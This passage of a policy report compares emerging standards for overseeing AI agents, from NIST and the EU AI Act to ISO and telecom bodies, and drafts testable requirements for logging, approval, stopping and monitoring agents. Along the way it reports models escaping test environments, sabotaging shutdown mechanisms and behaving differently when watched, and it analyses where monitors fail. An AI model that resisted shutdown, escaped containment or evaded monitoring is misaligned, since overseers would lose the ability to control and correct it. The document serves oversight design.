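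The Foundation's three-year start-up period is the only part of these arrangements with an end date, and only two people can propose a change to MCP's rules. This weakens the argument, which supporters might make, that a young project needs firm leadership and can open up later. Bucknall and colleagues consider it unrealistic for dissatisfied developers to copy the open-source protocol and start a rival, because the companies most able to support one already back MCP.

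Other Linux Foundation projects weaken the argument that speed requires this much control. At PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, a large enough majority of core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. Kubernetes' parent foundation has a board for companies that use its software but do not sell it. A similar board for MCP would represent the companies that lose money when an agent pays the wrong person.

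However, opening up the leadership would not by itself produce oversight requirements. The IETF is more open and still declined to design for wiretapping, whereas the committee that wrote the US interception standard gave law enforcement agencies a vote. Government bodies are the most likely to insist on an audit log or a stop command. They can join the Agentic AI Foundation, the organisation behind the main agent protocols, free of charge as associate members, but associates currently have no vote.

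### Agents at the IETF, W3C and OpenID Foundation

The IETF wrote most of the specifications that MCP uses for authorisation. The new registration method is still an IETF draft, so MCP's maintainers do not fully control how it develops.

Two IETF groups are working on problems that AI systems cause for websites. One, AI Preferences, is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, for instance in training (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). The group does not try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them. The other, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for automated visitors to prove their identity cryptographically. A website could use it to tell a genuine shopping agent from a program imitating one, but not to check whether the agent's owner had approved the purchase.

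The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages, hosts a community group that is drafting WebMCP. WebMCP would let a web page offer its functions as tools to an agent in the user's browser. Community groups can publish specifications, but these are not W3C standards. The OpenID Foundation, which writes protocols for logging in to online services, has a community group on identity management for AI. Like NIST's agent identity project, the group focuses mainly on who an agent is and what it may do.

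These efforts deal mostly with identity, permission and connection. They would help a company identify which agent made a payment and on whose behalf, but none is mainly about recording an agent's actions or stopping it partway through a task.

Approval is the one area where an existing identity standard already goes further. In 2021 the OpenID Foundation completed a protocol called CIBA that lets one system request a person's approval on a separate device. It would suit the invoice example, although it was not designed for AI agents. The agent's software would ask the company's login service for permission to pay. The service would send the request to an employee's phone and issue the software a token only after the employee accepted. When an MCP server asks for confirmation, the agent's client can invent the answer, but it could not do so here because the answer would not pass through it.

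## Formal standards for AI agent oversight

The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, logging payments and asking someone to confirm them. Governments and formal standards bodies are better placed to require such measures, and several have started work. By December 2026, the United States had produced mostly advice. The European Union had legislated requirements for logging and human oversight, but had postponed them because the standards for meeting them were late.

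### NIST's agent initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative encourages industry to write standards. NIST also wants to keep US influence in international bodies, support open-source agent protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity. The National Science Foundation pays for some of the security work on open-source software.

The NIST centre in charge of the initiative has changed its name twice. It was once the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when it launched the initiative, and by October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump relabelled AI as "super intelligence" (Croxton, *'Super Intelligence'*,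 2026).

The centre began by issuing a request for information in January. According to Pillsbury, it asked how people should supervise agents in live systems, when an agent should refer a decision to a person, and how companies can trace what an agent did. The centre also planned listening sessions, starting in April, with finance, health care and education organisations about what was stopping them from using agents.

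NIST's identity work began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, and Pillsbury expected it to lead to a demonstration of how existing login and permission standards could cover agents. Fisher (2026) argued in an August blog post, *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) turned to design principles in an October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Blog posts can influence engineers, but products can't conform to them, so this work is still what 3GPP would call a study.

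On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The draft is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary, which matters because disputed terms prolonged the US wiretapping case for years.

NIST's definitions of an incident are not yet consistent. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, proposed two categories, one for attacks on an AI system and the other for harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. In October, NIST and two security agencies defined a "control incident" by whether the agent breaks its operator's rules or safeguards, even if nobody outside is affected. If the invoice agent tried to pay a supplier it had no authority to pay, and the bank refused, this would probably not be an incident under the May proposal, because there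 was no harm, but it would be at least a near-miss under the October definition. Anyone writing a rule that requires companies to report incidents would have to choose between these definitions.

NIST intends to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its bulletin on the official report of the May workshop. NIST also intends to work on monitoring, evidence collection, and the division of responsibility between those who develop, deploy and use AI. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, so there is no lack of interest, but the bulletin gives no date for the new guidelines.

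### The October practices for "rogue" agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed US text on controlling agents. Journalists, including Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, described it as guidance on rogue agents, but the agencies themselves write about control incidents.

It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

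The ten practices cover five stages: preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. They are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies add that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents, so an accounts department with an invoice agent is at the edge of the intended audience. (NIST deals with monitoring AI after deployment in a separate report.)

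NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices as instructions, such as "limit" and "route", without using "shall" or "should". The choice of verb makes no legal difference because the whole document is voluntary. The right-hand column below is a judgement about which of the instructions a standards body could copy into a binding text.

| Instruction | Could two auditors reach the same verdict? |
|---|---|
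| Route any network access the agent needs through a monitored gateway | Yes. Try to connect without going through the gateway |
| Use a strict list of permitted network destinations "where possible" | Only on whether a list exists. They could disagree about what was possible |
| Limit the agent's access to what its task requires | Only if someone has written down what the task requires |
| Build mechanisms to "rapidly" block or terminate an agent's activity | Only if someone sets a time limit |
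| Run drills for control incidents | Yes on whether a drill took place, but there is no minimum frequency |

The gateway instruction is the best of these because it specifies something an auditor can look for and has no qualifying phrase. The shutdown instruction matters more for safety but is weaker as a requirement. One auditor might accept ten minutes as "rapid", though an invoice agent could make many payments in that time, while another might insist on ten seconds.

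Another practice is for each organisation to write a control policy that sets out its response to defined scenarios, and to build software that enforces the policy automatically. This is close to the seven-part rule Koch proposed, except that the organisation chooses the scenarios and responses. An auditor could check that the software follows the policy, but following the practice doesn't ensure that the policy is strict enough.

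Some of the advice conflicts with what AI companies now do. The agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to watch an agent under test. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors because there was too much data for people to read. A standard that requires human oversight would therefore need to specify which events a person must see.

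The agencies also recommend using independent external auditors and involving senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. Critics quoted by Johnson say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known research groups, including METR, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Accreditation would help here. The GSMA's scheme for network equipment uses accredited laboratories, but the October practices include no equivalent for agents.

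A different complaint came in December, when Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask organisations to set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But the developer is free to disregard the document, so a company whose systems an agent has broken into cannot insist on any of this.

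### A US standard on frontier AI risk

A formal American standard is also under way. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) invited companies, academics, officials and civil society groups to join INCITS 594202x, a project of the ANSI-accredited US committee for information technology standards (INCITS). The project will produce a framework for managing the risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI, including its possible use to create cybersecurity or biological threats.

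Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". He has also complained that ISO/IEC took four to five years over its own AI risk standard, so the INCITS project will be a fair test of whether a national committee can move faster.

The INCITS risk management framework, which is not yet finished, seems unlikely to contain many runtime requirements. Such frameworks normally tell an organisation how to identify, assess and reduce risks, but let it choose the particular controls. The standard could still require a developer to decide when an agent must be stopped and to keep evidence that the stop works. It will be voluntary, but a 1995 law directs US federal agencies to use consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own, so the finished text could be used in government purchasing.

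### Logging and human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is much closer to a runtime requirement than anything the US government has published. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide and deploy these systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it.

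These duties depend on what a system is used for, and the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but one that pays invoices probably isn't, even though it could lose its owner a lot of money.

Without a standard to define it, the stop requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is open to conflicting interpretations. The article calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Suppose a recruitment agent is halfway through sending 400 rejection letters when its overseer notices that the ranking is wrong and presses the button to stop it. One auditor might call this a safe state because the agent is doing nothing further. Another might say that 200 people have been wrongly rejected, and that a safe halt would also have flagged their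 letters for correction. Both readings would be reasonable. Auditors could also disagree about when the requirement applies, since the Act requires this and other oversight abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 12 has a similar weakness for most high-risk systems. Their logs must record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, but the provider has to decide which events those are. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article gives a minimum list: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Two auditors using that list would almost certainly agree on whether a log complied. There is no obvious reason why a standard could not include a comparable list for agents, covering the tool called, the inputs, the result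 and the approver.

### Europe's late standards

The European Commission meant harmonised standards to fill these gaps. In May 2023, before the Act was final, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including logging and human oversight, by 30 April 2025. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which put logging, transparency and human oversight in one draft, prEN 18229-1, and missed the deadline.

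The committee's makeup also drew criticism. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 of its members in early 2025 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies and a small share from civil society groups. Organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses can take part, some with EU funding, but the national standards bodies cast the votes. This resembles 3GPP, where companies that can spare engineers also write most of the text. But this committee's work also covers people's fundamental rights, on which an engineer from a software company has no special expertise.

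In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026. They allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry, without the usual second vote, and gave several of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. This probably saved months, but it removed one of the stages at which outsiders and smaller countries could object.

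The Commission then moved to postpone the duties themselves. The rules for uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than those two dates. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Judging by the telecom record, they were right. If a duty begins only when the standard is finished, a company that dislikes the duty has a reason to prolong the committee's debate. The FCC chose a fixed date for broadband wiretapping for much the same reason. But the case for the postponement is also reasonable.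 Without a standard, each company would have had to guess what a "safe state" is, and a wrong guess would hurt small companies most.

The Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard or deliver an inadequate one. Following these specifications likewise gives a presumption of compliance. This resembles the FCC's power to write interception requirements when the industry's standard was deficient. The threat is credible only to the extent that the Commission can write detailed technical rules, and it would need many of the same experts the standards bodies rely on.

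After CEN and CENELEC publish a European standard, the Commission must still cite it in the EU's Official Journal before it gives a presumption of compliance with the Act. Companies have about a year left before the first of the new dates, and they need some of that time to change their products.

### ETSI, ISO/IEC and the ITU

ETSI has moved faster than JTC 21, but on a narrower subject. Around the start of 2026 it issued EN 304 223, a European standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems, developed from a British government code of practice. The standard covers a system from design to disposal.

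Like MCP, the standard requires some measures and only recommends others. Operators "shall" log system and user actions, to support investigations among other purposes, but developers and operators only "should" build in capabilities for human oversight. A company can therefore conform without giving anyone the means to approve or refuse an agent's actions, although if it relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must support that oversight with technical measures. The logging clause is stronger, but two auditors could still disagree about whether "system actions" means every tool call or only the larger steps. An investigator trying to trace a fraudulent payment would need a record of every call.

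EN 304 223 is voluntary, and it is not one of the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act. It is more likely to be used in contracts, where a buyer can make compliance a condition.

ISO/IEC's joint AI committee works on oversight more directly. Its document on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105, is titled as guidance, so an auditor can't fail a company for departing from it. A separate project, ISO/IEC 24970, deals with AI system logging and could supply some of the detail missing from Article 12.

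ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier text published in 2024 on the controllability of automated AI systems, deserves more attention than it has had. It covers how a person can observe a system's state, take control from it and hand control back, and how to test all this. It also treats handover as a process that takes time and can go wrong. That is a more useful starting point for a stop command than the word "rapidly", because a standard could require a supplier to measure and publish the time taken.

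International standards do not automatically satisfy European law. ISO/IEC's management standards deal mainly with risks to the organisation that uses them, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 can adopt an international text where it fits but has had to write other standards itself, which partly explains its delay.

The ITU is at the earliest stage. Its focus group on trustworthy agents, launched on 9 July 2026, can collect use cases, compare existing work and propose requirements. One of the ITU's regular study groups would then have to turn a proposal into a formal Recommendation. Although the ITU is a UN agency, its Recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The group's main advantage is its reach, because the ITU's members include governments that have no engineers at the IETF or seats at the Agentic AI Foundation.

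### Agents inside telecom networks

Telecoms bodies are also preparing for agents on mobile networks. The use cases in 3GPP's 6G studies include agents that act for a subscriber and agents that help to run the network. A network-management agent might detect congestion at a football stadium and move capacity there from a neighbouring area. If it gets this wrong, people elsewhere may be unable to make calls, so the operator needs a way to see and reverse the change.

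None of this is binding yet. Even if a working group proposed a mandatory "undo" function for network agents now, operators would be unlikely to have it in service before 2029 or 2030 because of the 6G timetable. The study stage is still the best time for an outsider to suggest such a requirement.

ETSI's industry specification group on experiential networked intelligence has been describing how agents could manage parts of a core network. Companies that choose to join the group write its reports and specifications, which do not go through the national votes that a European standard needs. They can be useful to engineers early on, but a regulator has little reason to treat them as settled.

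### What is binding in December 2026

| Text or project | What it covers at runtime | Wording | Force now |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST identity work, February to October 2026 | Who an agent is and what it may do | Concept paper and blog posts | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Access limits, monitoring, shutdown | Instructions | Voluntary |
| INCITS 594202x, announced June 2026 | Probably little, as a risk framework | In preparation | None |
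| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14, 2024 | Logs, human oversight, stopping | "Shall" | Law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Logs and human oversight | "Shall" for logs, mostly "should" for oversight | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Guidance | Voluntary |
| ITU focus group, July 2026 | Identity, accountability, human control | Preparatory work | None |
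| 3GPP 6G studies | Agents on mobile networks | Studies | None |

Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Since August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the invoice agent writes to a supplier's employee to query a charge, the employee should be able to tell that it is AI. This runtime requirement is easy to test, but it gives nobody the power to stop the agent. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Because that duty falls on the model's developer, it does not require the company running the agent to keep a log of payments.

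A contract is the quickest way for that company to make any of this binding. A bank could copy the gateway instruction from the October practices into its agreement with an agent supplier this month, add a time limit for the stop command, and refuse to accept the product until it passed both tests.

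## Which oversight mechanisms can be written as testable requirements

A bank that wants to hold an agent supplier to its promises needs requirements that a tester can check. Most official advice on agents is not quite specific enough for that. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which contains more than a hundred recommended practices for organisations that build or use agents. The agencies describe the relevant standards as immature and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out an agent with access to a bank account.

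Many of these practices can be rewritten as "shall" sentences with only small changes. The indented requirements below are examples with invented numbers, and no standards body has adopted them.

### Agent identity

> Each agent shall identify itself to every tool with its own cryptographic credential. The tool shall refuse any agent that is missing from the operator's register.

To test a requirement that only registered agents can use a tool, a tester registers one agent, leaves another unregistered, and has both call a payment tool. Only the registered agent should get through. The tester can then count the agents running and compare the total with the register, because a company has little control over an agent it does not know about.

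Within one company this is fairly cheap. The company pays to issue and renew credentials, and the tool's supplier pays to check them. Between companies, much of the necessary infrastructure does not exist. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, in response to NIST's request for information, points out that the A2A protocol secures the channel between two agents but does not tell either agent who built the other, what model it runs or how its scaffolding works. A2A's signed cards, which arrived the same month as that response, help only with identifying who built an agent.

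Hayum and colleagues want a trusted company to sign a statement about what an agent is running, but who can sign depends on who controls the software. A developer that offers its model over the internet can confirm which model and version is running, but not which tools and instructions a customer has added. A cloud provider hosting an openly available model can confirm the model, and also the scaffolding if that runs on the same cloud. When a company runs everything on its own computers, outsiders may have to rely on what the company tells them.

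Passing the test shows that the tool can identify which agent is calling, but not that the agent is behaving well, since an agent hijacked by a fraudster still has a valid credential.

### Limits on permissions

> The system shall check the agent's permissions at every tool call and refuse any call they do not cover. The agent shall not be able to extend its own permissions.

A tester could try to pay a supplier who is not on the approved list. In a second test, the tester could withdraw a permission halfway through a task and repeat a call that had worked before. The second test catches a fault that the agencies illustrate with a customer-support agent whose software checked permissions only at start-up and kept relying on the stored result after an attacker had taken over one of its components.

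A tester can send forbidden calls directly to the permission check, without having to persuade the agent to misbehave. The check is ordinary software, so it should refuse them the same way every time. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report for NIST by Rao, Keller and colleagues, notes that an agent given the same task twice may act differently each time. A test that depends on the model's choices could therefore pass one day and fail the next.

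In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) argues that controls of this kind should come first, with AI systems that monitor other AI systems used only as a supplement. Mallah wrote the response for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. It describes permission limits and audit logs as mature ideas in cybersecurity that companies have "severely underimplemented" for agents.

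The effort involved probably explains much of this. Someone at the company has to work out what each agent needs and revise that list when the job changes, whereas granting broad access takes a minute. Mallah thinks the most effective remedy is to make clear that companies are legally liable when their agents cause harm.

Permissions can also depend on where information came from. Hayum and colleagues describe a research system called CaMeL, which records the origin of each piece of data and uses ordinary code to decide where it may go. With this system, the payment tool could refuse an account number taken from an emailed invoice unless it matched the details on file for that supplier. A tester could check this with one altered invoice. But the method relies on people writing good rules, and it works less well for free text, since a misleading summary of a contract may not break any rule.

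Passing these tests does not prove that the permissions are sensible, or that the live system has the same settings as the one tested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of the summer's escapes from test environments to another company's misconfigured setup, which let Claude models reach the internet. Testing the intended settings would have missed this, so a standard should require the operator to repeat the test on the live system and after each change to it.

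### Action logs

> For every tool call, the system shall record the agent, tool, inputs, result, time and any approver. The agent shall not be able to change or delete the record, and the operator shall keep it for six months.

A tester has the agent make 200 known calls, including some the system should refuse, and compares the log with the payment tool's records. The system fails if any entry or field is missing. The tester then uses the agent's credentials to try to delete an entry. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs.

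The operator pays for storage, which is cheap if the log contains only actions. If a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and each entry is 2 kilobytes, six months of records come to about 365 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. If the log also included the model's full input and output before each action, at perhaps 200 kilobytes a time, the total would be about 36 terabytes. The company could still afford to store that, but its staff could not read it. The agencies warn that such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the useful parts hard to find.

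Mallah nevertheless wants logs to include how the agent broke down its goal and which plans it considered, because a list of results does not explain what led to them. This would help investigators, but it is weaker as a requirement. A tester can confirm that the system saved the model's written reasoning, but not that this reasoning led to the action. The problem may be growing, as *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

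Keeping records longer preserves more evidence but reduces privacy. The six months in the draft is the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems. Hayum and colleagues suggest voluntary guidelines with a shorter minimum, such as 30 days, for data about agents' interactions that companies could use only to identify incidents and manage risk. They note that some AI providers attract business customers by promising to keep no inputs or outputs. Keeping records for only 30 days would limit what a thief could steal, but a company that checks its accounts every quarter might discover a fraud after the records had been deleted.

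Even a complete log can make an attack look legitimate. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log shows a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do.

### Human approval of high-impact actions

> The system shall hold any payment above €5,000, and any other action on the operator's published list, until a named person approves it. The agent shall not be able to change the list or supply the approval.

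After confirming that a payment of €5,001 waits for approval, a tester tries to release it from the agent's own account. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Hayum and colleagues agree, and cite an agent that deleted all the files on a user's hard drive after misunderstanding an instruction. They add that an agent creates "merely an illusion of oversight" if it takes 50 actions and presents three for approval. If the list of actions that need approval is published, a tester can check whether any of the other 47 should have waited too.

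The operator bears most of the burden, in reviewers' time. Suppose 5,000 of its agents' 1,000,000 daily actions need approval. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request and works six hours a day can handle 180, so the operator needs 28 reviewers. If every action needed approval, it would need more than 5,500.

The reviewers' task is also monotonous. If 10 of the 5,000 requests are harmful, each reviewer sees a harmful one about every three working days, after roughly 500 harmless ones. Cutting each review to 30 seconds would reduce the team to seven, but few people could properly check an invoice against a purchase order that quickly. Experts told NIST that requiring human involvement raises costs, and Rao and colleagues cite warnings from research that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems.

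The agencies recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and reversibility, which would help a company keep its list short. An agent could draft an email to a supplier without asking anyone, for example, but would need approval to send a large payment, which the company may never recover.

Passing the test does not show that the person reads the request. Planting false invoices would measure that, but only for one team in one period, so the result is weak evidence about the product and is better suited to a regular report by the operator.

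### Stopping an agent

> Within 10 seconds of an authorised stop command, the system shall refuse all further tool calls from the agent and from any agent it has started, and shall list the actions left unfinished.

The tester starts a long run of payments, has a second agent handle part of it, and sends the stop command. Any call that the payment tool accepts more than ten seconds after that command is a failure. The tester should repeat the test when the system is busy.

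The software should enforce a stop by cancelling credentials and blocking calls, without relying on the model to cooperate. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

A standard could derive the time limit from the loss that a company is prepared to accept:

maximum loss after the command = payments per second × seconds to stop × largest payment allowed without approval

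An agent that makes five payments a second, each up to €5,000, could spend €250,000 in ten seconds. If the company limits it to one payment every ten seconds, the figure falls to €5,000. A standard could therefore set the maximum loss and let each company choose whether to stop the agent faster or slow its payments. This would follow ISO/IEC's preference for performance requirements over design requirements.

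The supplier pays to build the stop function, but stopping the agents halts work at the operator's expense, which can make people reluctant to do it. Mallah warns that a company may keep the authority to shut its agents down but lose the staff and skills to manage without them, and writes that "nominal authority is not functional capacity". An auditor could test for that capacity by asking the accounts department to pay invoices for a day with the agents switched off.

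Even a perfect stop function cannot recover payments that have already settled, and someone has to notice the problem before using it. At one payment every ten seconds, an hour's delay could cost €1.8 million. Because agents can act faster than people respond, Mallah wants automatic monitors on higher-risk systems to be able to trigger a shutdown themselves. Whether that is practical depends on how often the monitors are wrong.

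### Automatic monitoring of behaviour

> The monitor shall flag at least 90% of the harmful actions in an agreed test set, and no more than 1% of the harmless ones.

There is no agreed test set for a monitoring requirement, even though it looks as precise as the other requirements. In their March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and that they lacked high-quality reference data to judge whether a system was performing correctly. Suitable measures also vary by use, which makes a common standard harder to write. In its summary of the report, NIST (2026) lists among the open questions how often to monitor and how to combine automated monitoring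 with human checks.

Rare events make the accuracy figures misleading too. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 10 of the company's 1,000,000 daily actions are harmful. A monitor that meets the draft requirement catches 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. If reviewers handled alarms at the same rate as approval requests, the company would need 56 of them to find nine harmful actions, and would still miss the tenth. If each alarm stopped an agent, there would be about 10,000 stoppages a day.

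False alarms are the main problem. Catching all ten harmful actions would barely help, since only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000.

A company can increase the share of alarms that are real by monitoring fewer actions. If all 10 harmful actions are among the 5,000 that already need approval, and the monitor checks only those, it raises 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones. Roughly one alarm in seven is then real, which is enough for reviewers to use the alarms to decide where to look first. The agencies also recommend using several independent monitors. If two monitors of the same quality made unrelated mistakes, and the company acted only when both raised an alarm, about one in 13 of these shared alarms across all 1,000,000 actions would be real. However, the pair would catch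 only about eight of the ten harmful actions, and monitors built on similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

A pass would also provide little evidence about harmful actions unlike those in the test set. The agencies acknowledge that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. Rao and colleagues add that some models seem to behave differently when someone is monitoring them. Two competent testers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same product, and their verdicts might not hold once the product was in use.

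Developers are working on monitors that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey explains that as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, Anthropic and others expect to catch fewer problems by reading outputs and written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the company in the invoice example used a model over the internet, it could not build such a monitor, because it would have no access to the model's internal activity. The developer would have to provide the monitor and would know far more than the customer about how well it worked.

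The developer or operator pays for the computing needed for monitoring, and the operator pays people to investigate alarms. Workshop participants told NIST that suppliers won't build monitoring until customers want it, since otherwise nobody has a reason to pay for it.

A standard would also have to specify what happens after an alarm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action, such as isolating a model from other systems. A monitor that reviews yesterday's payments can tolerate more false alarms than one that blocks payments, but it cannot prevent the first loss.

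Monitoring groups of agents is even harder. Mallah says that watching each agent separately cannot reveal harmful behaviour that emerges from their interactions, and that no validated method exists for detecting it.

### What is ready for a standard

| Readiness | Requirements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for a standard | Agent identity within a company, permission checks, action logs, holding listed actions for approval, stopping an agent | A tester can check ordinary software and get the same result each time |
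| Ready for a reporting duty only | How well reviewers catch false requests, how many of a monitor's alarms are real, what model and scaffolding an outside agent uses | Companies can disclose the facts, but there is no sound basis for a pass mark or no common way to verify them |
| Still research | Minimum accuracy for behavioural monitors, monitors of internal activity, detecting harmful coordination between agents | No agreed test exists |

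Human approval appears in two rows because a standard can require the software to wait for a person but cannot yet set a reasonable minimum for how carefully that person checks. Identity is similarly split because a company can control its own register but has to rely on someone else's statement about an outside agent.

A reporting duty could require each operator to publish quarterly figures on how many actions its monitor examined, how many it flagged and how many of those turned out to be harmful. Mallah also wants mandatory, lightweight reporting of incidents above a certain scale, because companies have reasons not to disclose them voluntarily. Companies would need common definitions to make the figures comparable. Hayum and colleagues propose a shared classification of abnormal agent behaviour, modelled on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams already use.

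These reports would not show the harmful actions that a monitor missed, so operators should also have people check a random sample of the actions it did not flag. Even a large sample may include no cases of a very rare harm. If one in a million unflagged actions were harmful, a reviewer checking 180 a day would take about 15 years, on average, to find one. A committee would therefore also need incident reports from banks, suppliers and others outside the company before it could set a credible accuracy requirement.

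## What the telecom record predicts for AI agents

Permission checks, action logs and stop commands may be ready to standardize, but researchers disagree about how much of this work standards bodies should do.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI. They compare standards with actual regulation, with its slow procedures and shortage of experts. One example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed duties on developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. A few months after the governor vetoed it in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with far less computing. Mueller and Yoo think people who build AI are less likely than regulators to be surprised by such changes. They add that voluntary standards compete, so bad ones can fail, whereas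 a regulator's mistake binds everyone until the regulator corrects it.

Mueller and Yoo accept that large companies can dominate a committee, but believe good rules can manage this. If civil society groups made up 15% of a committee and most of them objected to a text, the other 85% might still approve it under ordinary consensus rules. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each category of participants, and covering the costs of groups that cannot afford to attend. They also expect chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers to check one another because their interests differ.

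The telecom record gives more support to the claim that standards bodies have the necessary expertise than to the claim that they can resist capture. 3GPP never set a date by which networks had to protect user data from tampering, even though manufacturers and operators have different interests. Requiring separate consensus in each group would also let suppliers veto a mandatory approval step.

Mueller and Yoo concede that companies may ignore a standard that brings them only costs. They rely on bad publicity, existing liability law and the threat of regulation to make companies comply. Bad publicity has little effect when customers cannot see a company's settings, as with 5G. The threat of regulation worked for wiretapping because Congress had already imposed a duty through CALEA and given the FCC power to write the rules itself. Their argument is therefore strongest where a similar law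 is already in place.

### Settled and unsettled problems

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, are more doubtful. They interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, and one interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because new members reopened points that were nearly settled.

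Roberts and Ziosi recommend that traditional standards bodies work on well-understood "trailing-edge" problems and mostly write management procedures. Faster institutions, such as government AI safety institutes, would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems such as testing new models. The traditional bodies have a fast-track procedure, but Roberts and Ziosi think it is still slow relative to the pace of AI and easier for companies to capture because it involves less scrutiny.

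Their division of labour is sensible, but fairness is an unusually hard case, and they don't claim it represents every area. One interviewee said that a standard based on a US rule for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. A log of payments raises fewer disputes of this kind. Some detailed technical requirements for agents, such as permission checks and audit logs, are already settled. A formal body could write precise tests for these now and leave behavioural monitors to the safety institutes.

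### How agents differ from phones

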